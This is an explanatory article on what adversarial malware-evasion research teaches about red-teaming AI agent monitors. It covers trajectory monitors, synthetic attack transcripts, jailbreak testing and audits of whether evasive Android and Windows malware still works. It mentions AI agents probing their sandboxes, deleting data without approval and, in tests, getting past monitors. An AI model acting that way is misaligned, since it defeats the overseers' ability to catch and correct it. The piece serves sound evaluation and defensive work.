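# What adversarial malware research teaches about stress-testing AI agent monitors

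## Why compare malware detectors with AI agent monitors?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and uses the results to choose its next step, often without a person watching. An agent monitor is a second system, often another language model, that reads the agent's actions and flags unsafe ones. Similarly, a malware detector examines files and flags those that look like malicious software. Both check large numbers of mostly harmless items, and in both cases a person or an AI may have made the harmful ones look harmless.

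Engineers test malware detectors and agent monitors by red-teaming them, which means playing the adversary. In automated red-teaming, software or a model produces the attacks. To test an agent monitor this way, engineers can automatically rewrite records of unsafe behaviour and count how many the monitor still catches. Malware researchers have run the same kind of test on detectors for over a decade, and much of what they have learned is about how such tests go wrong.

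### What an agent monitor reads

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs during a task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of information in each step: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment sent back. If an agent is repairing a failing software test, for example, one step might contain its reasoning that a configuration file is wrong, a message announcing the edit, the edit itself, and the error that followed. Agents that resolve issues in software projects often need more than 40 steps, and the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

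Huo and colleagues argue that many failures show up only in this record, because an early mistake can affect every later step while the final answer still looks fine. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating agents and also concludes that trust in an agent has to rest on whole trajectories in context, and that testing its parts separately is not enough. Its research agenda includes runtime monitoring and the generation of adversarial trajectories. About four fifths of the papers it counts date from 2025 or 2026, so the field is young and has few established practices of its own.

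### What developers report about monitors

Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) lists monitoring data, along with capability evaluations and alignment audits, as evidence about the capabilities and tendencies of its model Claude Opus 4. A year later, monitors were in routine use. OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level. In September 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to outside customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra announces monitoring for all tool-using work in external deployment, "with significant compute cost".

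These systems differ in when they act. Offline monitors review actions after the agent has taken them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes two, which cover some internal traffic in full and only a sample of the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier for test environments. When a model aggressively probes its enclosure or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The production monitor in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) falls between the two. It runs while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI concedes that it may miss misbehaviour and that harm can happen before it steps in. It reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers) together with the actions, inputs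 and outputs.

Neither company treats monitoring as the main defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it a second layer that cannot replace good alignment, meaning a model that does not attempt unauthorised actions. A second layer is useful only if it works when the first one fails, which is hard to observe because serious failures are rare.

OpenAI rates the severity of agent behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 covers behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, level 4 has only ever appeared as a false alarm or in synthetic evaluations that check the monitor, so any evidence that the monitor can catch such behaviour comes from constructed cases. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI,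 explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both build transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, then check whether the monitor flags them. It adds that the resulting figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Malware researchers encountered a version of that condition years earlier.

### How a learned malware detector works

The oldest malware detectors compare a file's signature, a kind of fingerprint, with a database of known malware, so they catch only what somebody has already collected and confirmed. Learned detectors are meant to catch new malware too. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveys learned detectors for portable executable (PE) files, the standard format for Windows programs. At the end of 2020, the security company Kaspersky was detecting an average of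 360,000 malicious files a day, over 90% of them in this format.

A learned detector takes an object, here a program file, and converts it into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the size of its code, how many sections it has, and which operating system functions it uses. A trained model combines the features into a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the file looks more like the malware in the training data. The detector flags every file that scores above a threshold and lets the others through.

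The training data need labels, which can be unreliable. Researchers commonly submit each file to VirusTotal, a service that runs nearly 70 antivirus engines, and the engines often disagree. Some researchers then trust a single reputable engine and others take a vote, so whether a file is labeled malicious depends partly on convention, even before an adversary tries to evade detection.

Two numbers describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 files, 100 of them malware, and flags 90 of the malicious files and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%, but more than half of its 189 alarms are false because harmless files are so much more common. With a lower threshold, the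 detector might catch 96 malicious files, but if its false positive rate rose to 5%, it would also flag 495 harmless ones, and only about one alarm in six would be real.

A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything catches all malware. OpenAI accounts for both in its monitoring evaluations with a score called g-mean², which multiplies the detection rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A detector that flags everything would score zero, and the detector in the example would score 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89, at its first threshold.

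False positives add up even faster for agent monitors. At a false positive rate of 1%, ten million harmless trajectories would produce 100,000 false alarms. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from tens of millions of trajectories, which is at most one in ten thousand, so its alerting stage has to be far more selective than a detector with a 1% false positive rate. False alarms can also disrupt users, and OpenAI tells them that its safeguards may sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Human reviewers can also mistake correct flags for false alarms. Anthropic found that this had happened in some cases with faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

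### Changing a picture and changing a program

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a harmful input so that an already trained detector classifies it as harmless. The attacker does not alter the training data or the model.

Research on such attacks developed around images. In an example from Ling and colleagues, small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a Persian cat lead a classifier to label it a lionfish, though a person still sees a cat. Many of these attacks use the classifier's gradient, a calculation of how a small change in each pixel would move the score. The attacker adjusts the pixels slightly to move the score the desired way, then repeats. This works well because an image classifier takes in pixel values, and almost any grid of pixel values is a picture. Once the attacker has computed the altered values, there is no further work to turn them into an image.

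A program is much easier to break. The operating system uses the header of a Windows file to place the file in memory. Other parts of the file list the outside functions the program needs, or hold the information that lets its code run from the right address. Carelessly changing a few bytes can stop the file from loading or make it crash partway through. The file may also run without errors but no longer do what it did before. A researcher can easily miss this last problem, because the file still opens and gets past the detector even though the code that stole passwords has stopped working.

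Feature space is the numerical description of an object that a classifier computes and uses to label it. Problem space is the space of real objects, such as working programs or documents. The two nearly coincide for images but not for programs, where an attack that succeeds in one space may have no counterpart in the other. For example, an algorithm that adjusts only the numbers might calculate that a piece of malware would pass as harmless if it had 3.4 sections, or none. No such program exists, because a file has a whole number of sections and Windows needs at least one to load and run it. Even when the numbers look ordinary, it may be impossible to build a file that has those features and still does the damage.

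Ling and colleagues distinguish "adversarial features of malware" from an "adversarial malware file". Existing methods from image research can produce the features, but producing the file is much harder because it has to keep its format, still run, and still be malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues had earlier set out four formal constraints on attacks in the problem space, covering malware and other kinds of object.

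### When a miss counts

Agent trajectories resemble both images and programs. They are like images in that a language model can rewrite a transcript freely without breaking it, and the result is always readable text. But the text records events on real systems, and those behave more like programs. A model told to make an unsafe trajectory less conspicuous may remove the harmful step, replace it with a harmless one, or invent a tool output that no real system would have returned. In the first two cases, a monitor that doesn't flag the trajectory has made no mistake, because the harm is gone. In the third, it has missed something that could not have happened.

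Malware detection and agent monitoring share a testing problem. When a tester changes a harmful item and the detector misses it, the miss counts against the detector only if the item is still harmful.

Some AI developers already apply this reasoning to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had outside red-teamers look for jailbreaks that unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the task. The assessment first measures how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, and then how much capability the model loses under it. A jailbreak that leaves the model too impaired to write a working exploit is a lesser threat, much like malware that no longer runs. One measured portion of OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. People cannot judge every attack by hand at that scale, so the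 check for harm also has to be largely automatic, and it can make errors.

The comparison has limits. A researcher can run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and watch what it does, but the harm in a trajectory often depends on circumstances outside the commands themselves. One of OpenAI's examples of level 3 behaviour is deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user for approval, and the same deletion would be routine if the user had approved it. The adversaries also differ. Criminals have been disguising malware for as long as there have been detectors, whereas OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes get past monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to try. Malware research's experience of judging tests carries over most easily, while its particular detection rates and attacks are poor guides to a system that reads transcripts.

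Suppose a tool rewrites 1,000 unsafe trajectories and the monitor misses 300 of them. Somebody then checks the rewritten trajectories and finds that only 600 are still unsafe, of which the monitor missed 120. The miss rate on real attacks is 20%, so the raw rate of 30% made the monitor look weaker than it is. The raw rate can also be too low, because clumsy rewriting may leave traces that make it easy to flag trajectories that are no longer unsafe. If only 500 were still unsafe and all 300 misses were among them, the true miss rate would be 60%. If the monitor had missed just ten of the 1,000, that might mean only that the tool rewrote them badly. A developer who has only the raw count cannot tell whether the test made the monitor look stronger or weaker than it is.

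## What makes a changed malware sample a real attack?

The four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set out in 2020 are part of a formal definition of a real attack. The definition covers malware, photographs, audio, text, PDF documents and source code. The extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) keeps all four constraints and renames one.

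### From programs to numbers and back

The definition starts with the feature mapping φ (phi), which turns an object z into a list of numerical features x, so φ(z) = x. The object belongs to the problem space Z, and its features belong to the feature space X. The classifier computes a score h(x) from x alone. A positive score means malicious and a negative score means harmless.

The φ used by Drebin, an Android malware detector that many of these studies attack, discards a lot of information about an app. It records only whether the app contains each component on a long list, such as permissions and web addresses, with a 1 if the component is present and a 0 if it is absent. Two apps that use the same components for entirely different purposes therefore get the same features.

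An attacker working in feature space looks for a change δ (delta) that makes the score of x + δ negative. To turn this into working malware, the attacker needs a program z′ whose features are exactly x + δ, which means running φ backwards. Usually this can't be done, a difficulty researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. The mapping φ is not invertible, because a given list of features may fit many programs or none. It is also not differentiable, because a component is either present or absent. The attacker therefore has no gradient for working out how a small edit to the program would change its features, as there is for the pixels of an image.

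*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes two difficulties in attacking classifiers that identify a programmer from coding style. Moving one variable declaration a few lines down changes many features, including some that describe the syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the code. An attacker who edits code therefore has little control over which features change. If the attacker instead starts by computing feature values, those values may describe a syntax tree that the programming language doesn't allow.

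*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, still describes the mapping as lossy and neither invertible nor differentiable. The same difficulty arises outside software. *CaFA* (2025), which studies classifiers of database records, notes that feature-space attacks often have no real counterpart because they violate the data's integrity rules. For example, the monthly payments in an altered loan record might no longer add up to the total. *CaFA* also reports that no technique is known for generating real attacks across domains, so researchers keep devising new techniques for each kind of object.

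In practice, researchers either edit real objects and see how the score changes, or use a rough inverse of φ to choose promising edits. Either way, they have to extract the finished object's features and score it again, because those features may differ from the planned ones.

### The four constraints

A transformation, written T: Z → Z, takes an object and returns a changed one. An attack usually applies several transformations in sequence, and T can stand for the whole sequence.

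The first constraint limits the attacker to a set of *available transformations*, 𝒯. In a digital photograph, each pixel value has to stay a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who wants to fool a face recognition system with patterned glasses can use only colours that a printer can print. For their own Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues restricted themselves to adding code, to avoid damaging the malicious part. This constraint also rules out the program with 3.4 sections, since no sequence of edits can produce it.

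*Preserved semantics* means that the changed object still behaves as the original did. The original object z and the changed object T(z) must give the same result, ⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦T(z)⟧^τ, on every test τ (tau) in a set of automated tests Υ (upsilon). In one attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, the researchers opened each changed document in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what happens, and checked that the malicious network activity still occurred.

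*Plausibility* means that a person who looked at the object would take it for genuine. Π is a set of plausibility tests, typically manual, and each test π in Π returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The transformed object T(z) must pass every test, so π(T(z)) = 1 for every π in Π. Quiring and colleagues tested plausibility with 15 participants, who found it hard to tell transformed source code from unmodified code.

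The last constraint is *robustness to preprocessing*. Before classifying an object, defenders often clean it up, for example by compressing an image, filtering noise out of a recording or stripping unused code from a program. Any of these steps can undo an attack. The constraint requires that A(T(z)) = T(z) for every operation A in Λ (lambda), the set of such operations, which means that preprocessing leaves the changed object as it is. Read literally, this is too strict for some media, since compression alters almost any image. Preprocessing only has to preserve whatever the attack depends on. Quiring and colleagues left indentation and spacing alone because any code formatter would have erased such changes. The extended version calls this constraint "absent artifacts", which emphasizes the traces an attack leaves behind.

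A defender can still learn from attacks that fail this last test. After one attack on PDF malware detectors, the researchers found that the presence of font objects had been critical to the classification, although fonts have nothing to do with malice. Such a feature is easy for an attacker to exploit and just as easy for a defender to remove, so the attack is weak evidence of how the detector would do after a small repair.

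The four sets form the problem-space constraints, Γ (gamma) = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ}. Pierazzi and colleagues call a sequence of transformations valid, written T(z) ⊨ Γ, when it satisfies all four. They also used the constraints to compare eleven attacks from different fields, including their own. Three of the eleven had not explicitly considered preprocessing, and one attack on Windows malware detectors had no plausibility requirement. An earlier Android attack had broken most of the apps it modified.

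### Why "preserved" means "passed these tests"

Ideally, a checker would establish whether the original program and the changed one always behave alike. This question is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly and in finite time for every pair of programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally in 1951 that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do.

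For example, suppose program A deletes a file and stops, while program B first runs a calculation and deletes the file only if the calculation finishes. The two programs have the same effect exactly when the calculation finishes. A checker that could compare any two programs could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

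Researchers can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent. For example, consistently renaming a variable doesn't change what a program computes, and we can know that without running it. Quiring and colleagues cite undecidability as their reason for building their attack from changes of this sort, and they made each one preserve the program's behaviour as far as they could. But even if a change is sound in design, the software that carries it out may have a bug, so researchers also need to test the modified programs.

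A test can prove that a changed program behaves differently from the original, but it can't prove that the two always behave the same. If the original sends stolen contacts to a server and the changed one does not, the behaviour has changed. If both send them, the tester knows only that they behaved the same way under the conditions of that test. Some malware waits for a certain date before it acts. In a four-minute test on any other day, a copy whose harmful code no longer works would look the same as one whose harmful code is intact.

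So "preserved" always means "passed this set of tests", and researchers choose the tests. Suppose that 95 of 100 changed apps install, but only 40 still send the stolen contacts. If Υ contains only an installation test, the researchers could truthfully report that 95% of the apps satisfied their constraint. The formalism doesn't specify which tests belong in Υ, but it requires researchers to name the ones they used, so readers can judge whether those tests would have detected that an app no longer did harm.

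### Side-effect features

Even a valid change rarely produces exactly the features the attacker planned. For example, an attacker might want to add a system call to a malicious app because that call is common in harmless apps. The call needs valid inputs, so the attacker must also add code to prepare them. That code may depend on other code, and some of its names may clash with names already in the app. Any of this added code can introduce features the attacker didn't want.

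Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η (eta). The features of the real object are then φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η, where δ is the planned change.

In a toy example, a detector flags any sample that scores above zero, and a malicious sample starts at +2.0. The attacker finds a change in feature space that would lower the score by 2.5, to −0.5. But building a real program with that change introduces side effects that add 0.8, so the finished program scores 2.0 − 2.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 and the detector still catches it. A researcher who changed only the feature values, without building the program, would have recorded a successful evasion.

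Side effects can also help the attacker. If they had been worth −0.4, the finished program would have scored −0.9 and passed by a wider margin than planned. They arise from what the program needs in order to work, so there is no reason to expect them to move the score in a particular direction. They are also hard to predict, because adding the same code to two different programs can produce different side effects.

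An attacker can allow for side effects by aiming for a score well below the threshold. A planned change of −3.5 would lower the toy sample's score to −1.5, and side effects of +0.8 would raise it only to −0.7, which still passes. But if the attacker has already found the lowest score that any permitted change in feature space can reach, side effects can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

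The size of the side effects depends on the kind of object being changed. In the comparison of eleven attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues rated them as zero for images, audio and text, and roughly zero for attacks on PDF files and source code authorship. They were not negligible for attacks that move whole pieces of code from one program into another.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for the Android attack from 2020, after repairing its published software. Against Drebin, the attack planned an average of 5.0 feature changes and made 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them, it planned 13.3 and made 26.6. Yet the repaired attack got past both detectors every time. *PAD* (2023), a study of defences against evasion, similarly reports from preliminary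 experiments that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in a refined version of Drebin's feature space.

The number of side effects is therefore a poor predictor of how much they change the score. Fifteen unplanned features to which the detector gives little weight matter less than one to which it gives a lot. The toy sample shows how a planned evasion can fail, but such failures do not seem to have been common against Drebin and its relatives. Measuring how often they happen requires building the changed samples and scoring them with each detector.

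### When a real attack can exist

Feature-space attacks take much less effort to run than real ones, so it would be useful to know what we can conclude from them. Pierazzi and colleagues answer this with two theorems. Both use a second set of constraints, Ω (omega), which contains whatever the problem-space constraints, Γ (gamma), imply for the feature values. For example, a feature that records presence or absence has to be 0 or 1, and if the attacker can only add code, a 1 cannot become a 0. Some features, called conserved features, have to stay because the malware would stop working without them. Γ is at least as strict as Ω, since some requirements on real objects cannot be expressed as constraints on feature values.

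The first theorem gives a necessary condition for a real attack on an object. Some feature-space change δ* must satisfy Ω and make the classifier give the wrong answer. To prove this, suppose a real attack exists. It changes the object's features by some amount, side effects included. Because the attack satisfies Γ, that change also satisfies Ω, so it is itself a successful feature-space attack.

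This can give a defender a strong guarantee. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any sample with a positive total. If a malicious sample scores +2.0, and all the changes Ω permits could together lower the score by at most 1.6, the sample will always score at least +0.4. No attacker who keeps to those constraints can get it past the detector.

The guarantee depends on stating the constraints correctly. Suppose an analyst permits changes to at most 20 features and finds no attack. Nothing in Android stops a real attacker from changing 27, so the result doesn't cover that attacker. The analyst must also rule out every permitted change. This is possible when the score is a simple sum of weights, because the analyst can calculate the lowest possible score. For a neural network, the analyst may only be able to report that a particular search found no attack, which is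 not enough for the theorem to apply.

The converse of the theorem fails, as the toy sample shows, so a feature-space attack doesn't guarantee a real one. The feature-space attack scored −0.5, but the real object scored +0.3. Other edits might or might not have worked. Even if feature-space attacks succeed on every sample in a collection, real attacks could exist for all, some or none of those samples.

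Under the second theorem, an attacker is sure to succeed if a feature-space attack exists and, for every change δ that satisfies Ω, the attacker knows a valid transformation whose result has exactly the features x + δ. The attacker can then set every feature at will, with no side effects. Malware usually doesn't come close to allowing this, but digital images do, because anyone can change one pixel without changing the others.

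This second condition is sufficient but not necessary. An attacker who can freely control only some features can restrict the search to those, and even one who can't freely control any may find a working change by trial and error. Side effects make attacks harder to plan, but defenders can't rely on hard-to-control features to prevent them.

### The Android attack of 2020

Pierazzi and colleagues tried out their definition with an attack that adds code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware, and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. They attacked only the malicious test apps that each detector had caught, 5,330 for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Including malware that the detectors already missed would have inflated the success rate.

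The detectors missed every app that the attack software managed to produce. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The researchers concluded that attackers could make evasive malware in bulk, and described their work as the first demonstration that realistic adversarial apps were possible at scale.

The 100% leaves out the apps on which the software hit errors. The paper attributes these errors to bugs in a research tool, not to a theoretical obstacle, which is a fair reason to leave them out when asking what is possible in principle. If they are counted as failures, the attack as built succeeded on between 73.3% and 89.5% of the apps, depending on the detector and on how far past the threshold the attack aimed.

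The authors had weaker evidence that the changed apps were still harmful than that they evaded detection. They argued from the design of their changes that the malicious behaviour stayed the same, and they installed and started the changed apps on an emulator, a simulated phone. They acknowledged that this basic check could not explore every path through an app. When Scano and colleagues re-tested the original software, it produced only a few apps, which installed but failed to run.

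### Attackers need not keep changes small

Much of the research on adversarial examples requires the change to be small, which is not one of the four constraints. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticises this habit. It describes a standard set of rules, followed by well over fifty papers on defences, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change its numbers by no more than a fixed distance ε (epsilon). Depending on the paper, the distance may be the number of values changed, the largest change to any one value, or the ordinary straight-line distance.

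Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. A common example in the literature is a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. They point out that a vandal could knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers only want to see the fight.

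Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but changes many pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known classifier of handwritten digits whose defence had held up against the attacks it was designed for, which could change each pixel only by a limited amount. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, the classifier got every altered image wrong.

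At least two papers had proposed malware defences that assume an attacker changes only a few of the features the detector computes. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit. Malware authors need a program that does its job, and they care about the detector's features only when that helps them. In their classification of attackers, Gilmer and colleagues group malware with inputs that must carry a payload but can otherwise look like anything. They don't apply this criticism to some earlier security research on malware and spam, which had already used more realistic attackers.

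The four constraints, which came two years later, address most of this criticism. Instead of limiting the size of a change, they require that the attacker can make it, that the object still works and looks genuine, and that the change survives preprocessing. A change that adds a megabyte of code is acceptable if it meets all four constraints. The Android results also support Gilmer and colleagues. Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features than plain Drebin did, but the apps that evaded the two detectors had similar overall statistics. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overestimates how robust the hardened detector is.

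Part of the criticism still stands. The definition starts from an existing malicious object z and covers only what T can turn it into, but a malware author can write a new program from scratch. That program might steal the same passwords by a different method, and it would fail any test in Υ that compares its behaviour with the original's step by step. Some attackers also don't need plausibility. Pierazzi and colleagues had in mind someone who mass-produces inconspicuous malware, for whom odd-looking code is a risk. But where no person ever looks at the file, a plausibility test excludes attacks that would work.

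Constraints can therefore be too strict as well as too loose. If Υ is too loose, broken programs count as attacks, but if Υ or Π is too strict, researchers throw out working attacks and the detector looks stronger than it is. Stricter constraints also narrow the guarantee from the first theorem, which covers only attackers who satisfy them. For example, showing that no valid change to a known sample can succeed doesn't rule out an attacker who writes new malware from scratch.

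## How do researchers check that the harm survived?

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so researchers rely on tests. They call the share of changed samples that pass a stated test the functional rate. A June 2026 audit of Android attacks found that the same batch of samples had a functional rate of 100% on an easy test and zero on a harder one.

### From a file that builds to an app that behaves the same

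Suppose a researcher has changed an app that sends stolen contacts to a server, and wants to know whether it still does.

The easiest check is whether the changed app builds. Software unpacks the app, changes some of its parts and repacks it, and the repacking fails if the parts no longer fit together. A successful build shows that the file is well formed, but nobody has run the app. In their audit of ten earlier Android attacks, Scano and colleagues found two whose researchers checked only that the app built.

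A slightly stricter check is whether the app installs. Android has to accept the file, but it still runs none of the app's code. Engineers call a quick check of this kind a smoke test, though researchers differ on what it includes. Scano and colleagues use the term for building and installing the app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues also started each app as part of the smoke test in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), the preprint that first described the Android attack of 2020.

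The third level is to start the app. This can miss faults because Android examines the low-level code of each class (a unit of the program) only when it loads that class, so a fault can stay hidden until the user opens a screen that needs the faulty class. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), a study of attacks on Android detectors, tests at this level. The researchers installed each changed app on an emulator, ran it without interacting with it, and counted it as functional unless it crashed. They reasoned that an app that crashes early will probably never harm its user. That is a good reason to reject apps that crash, but it doesn't show that the others still do harm.

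At the fourth level, researchers use the app for a few minutes and then search the phone's log for fatal errors. This catches later crashes, but no error appears if the app simply fails to steal anything. Scano and colleagues point out that malicious code often runs in the background, where it needs no taps on the screen and leaves no visible entry in the log.

How the researchers use the app also matters. *PAD* relied on Android Monkey, a tool that taps and swipes at random, and treated two versions of an app as equivalent if they showed the same activities. By that test, at least 65 of 89 changed apps from one dataset (73%) and 58 of 84 from another (69%) kept their function. But random tapping reaches only part of an app, and the same taps are hard to repeat on the second version.

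At the fifth level, researchers compare behaviour traces. Programs use API calls to request services from the operating system, such as reading the contacts or opening a network connection. A researcher can record these calls while the original app runs, do the same for the changed app, and compare the two lists. None of the ten earlier attacks that Scano and colleagues reviewed had been tested this way.

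Even a matching trace doesn't prove harm, because the researcher sees only the calls that the software records. Scano and colleagues check whether the functions the original app called also appear in the changed app's trace. As they describe it, this check would pass an app that still connected to the server but sent it an empty list.

Researchers can sometimes observe the harm directly. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), which describes an attack on Windows malware detectors, includes a manual check of WannaCry, ransomware that encrypts its victim's files. The modified version still encrypted files in the sandbox. This is much better evidence than a clean log, but it covers only one sample, and that sample's harm is unusually easy to see.

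*When the Guard failed the Droid* tests whether a changed app is still malicious separately from whether it runs. Separating the two is sensible, but the test for malice is poor. The researchers submitted the original and the changed app to VirusTotal, and the changed app passed if no more antivirus engines flagged it than had flagged the original. An app that had lost its harmful code would probably pass too, since the engines would have less to flag.

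### Where and when to test

Malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and, if so, hides its harmful behavior. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly for this reason. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) instead tests its changes on harmless Windows programs, which have no reason to hide what they do. It tests each type of change separately before making any attack samples, and doesn't test the finished samples. This saves time and lets the researchers tell which change caused a failure.

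But such a test can't find faults that appear only when several changes are combined in one file, or only in malware. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on Windows detectors, reports a fault that depended on the particular file. Some of its malware kept extra data after the end of the program proper and apparently read it from a fixed position. The attack moved the data, and the malware no longer behaved as before. A test on harmless programs would have missed this unless some of them stored and read data in the same way.

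The time needed to run samples explains much of the weak testing. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) found few ways to verify that malware still worked and called running every sample in a sandbox inefficient and unrealistic. Scano and colleagues ran the original and changed versions of each app for four minutes each. At that pace, one phone would need about a month to test the 5,330 apps that Pierazzi and colleagues used to attack a single detector.

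### The audit of 2026

Scano and colleagues wanted to compare their attack, DroidBreaker, with earlier ones, but first had to get the earlier ones to work. They randomly picked 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught, leaving out apps with a protective wrapper because those tend to crash for unrelated reasons. After building and installing the changed versions, they randomly chose 50 for the longer tests.

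The researchers ran each original app and its changed version on an Android 11 phone. A program went through the screens of both versions in the same fixed order, while other software logged errors and calls to security-relevant functions. A changed app passed only if it had no fatal errors, never ran code that the attack had meant to leave idle, and made all the calls that the original had made.

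As released, the software for the 2020 attack built 4 of 100 apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM. All four installed, but none ran. Scano and colleagues traced the failed builds to an incompatibility between part of the attack software and the tool that edits the apps, and fixed it. After the repair, all 100 apps built and installed. They then ran 50 of the apps, and all 50 failed at startup.

The second fault came from surplus material that the editing tool had added to the apps and that Android refused to load. With this removed, all 50 apps ran without a fatal error. Scano and colleagues report in their results table that 32 apps kept their behaviour trace, a functional rate of 64%, but in the text they write that 38 passed, which is 76%. They don't explain the difference.

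ADE, another Android attack from 2020, did worse, producing no working file from any of the audit's apps. Scano and colleagues therefore tested modified apps that ADE's developers had published. All 50 installed, but 30 crashed and only 8 kept their original behaviour.

| Attack | Builds and installs | Runs without a fatal error | Keeps its behaviour trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, as released | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
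| 2020 attack, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 (38 in the text) |
| ADE, published samples | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

For the batch in the second row, a researcher who stopped after the installation test would have reported a functional rate of 100%, even though no app that anyone tried could start.

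The 2020 result may have been right when Pierazzi and colleagues published it, since their changed apps had started on an emulator. Scano and colleagues found that the attack was very sensitive to the versions of the Android tools used with it. They contacted the original team and tried several combinations of versions before settling on one. They ran the apps only on Android 11, so their results can't show how the apps would have behaved on the older emulator. Pierazzi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and the extended version of their paper predates the audit.

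The 18 apps that ran but did not keep their trace need a different explanation, because the compatibility problems were gone by then. The code that the attack adds is designed never to run, but Scano and colleagues suspect that the changes still affected the apps' execution and prevented some of the original calls. They consider this a likely cause but did not confirm it for each app.

One reason to doubt these results is that Scano and colleagues designed the test they used on competing attacks. They were also more lenient about their own failures. They blamed two of the four DroidBreaker failures on a tool that damages certain apps even when nobody changes anything, and the other two on gaps in the recording software. Similar problems could have affected the rival attacks. But 46 of 50 DroidBreaker apps passed the same test, so faulty tools and ordinary variation between runs probably account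 for only a few of the 18 failures. Scano and colleagues also list their test code as public, whereas they found no public test code for any of the ten earlier attacks.

To find out why two DroidBreaker apps had failed, the researchers unpacked the originals and repacked them without changes, and the apps still broke. This control is worth copying, because without it a researcher would have blamed the attack. The audit has no similar control for variation between runs. That would require running each original twice and counting how often the results differed.

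### Malware that does not repeat itself

That second control matters because malware often behaves differently each time it runs. Its behavior may depend on chance, for example, or on whether a server responds. If a changed sample behaves differently from the original, the change may have broken it, or the difference may be normal variation between runs.

*Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* compared one recording of each sample from before the change with one from after. A sample passed if it made the same calls in the same order with the same return values, ignoring calls the attack had added. All 18,000 samples passed, which is surprising because the test is strict and malware can vary from run to run. Perhaps these samples, or this sandbox, were unusually consistent.

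Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) tested *Tarallo*, another attack on Windows detectors, by running every sample five times before modifying it and five times after. They kept only the calls, with their parameters, that appeared in all five original runs. They counted a sample as preserving its function if each of those calls appeared in at least one of the five later runs, and 89% of the samples met this test.

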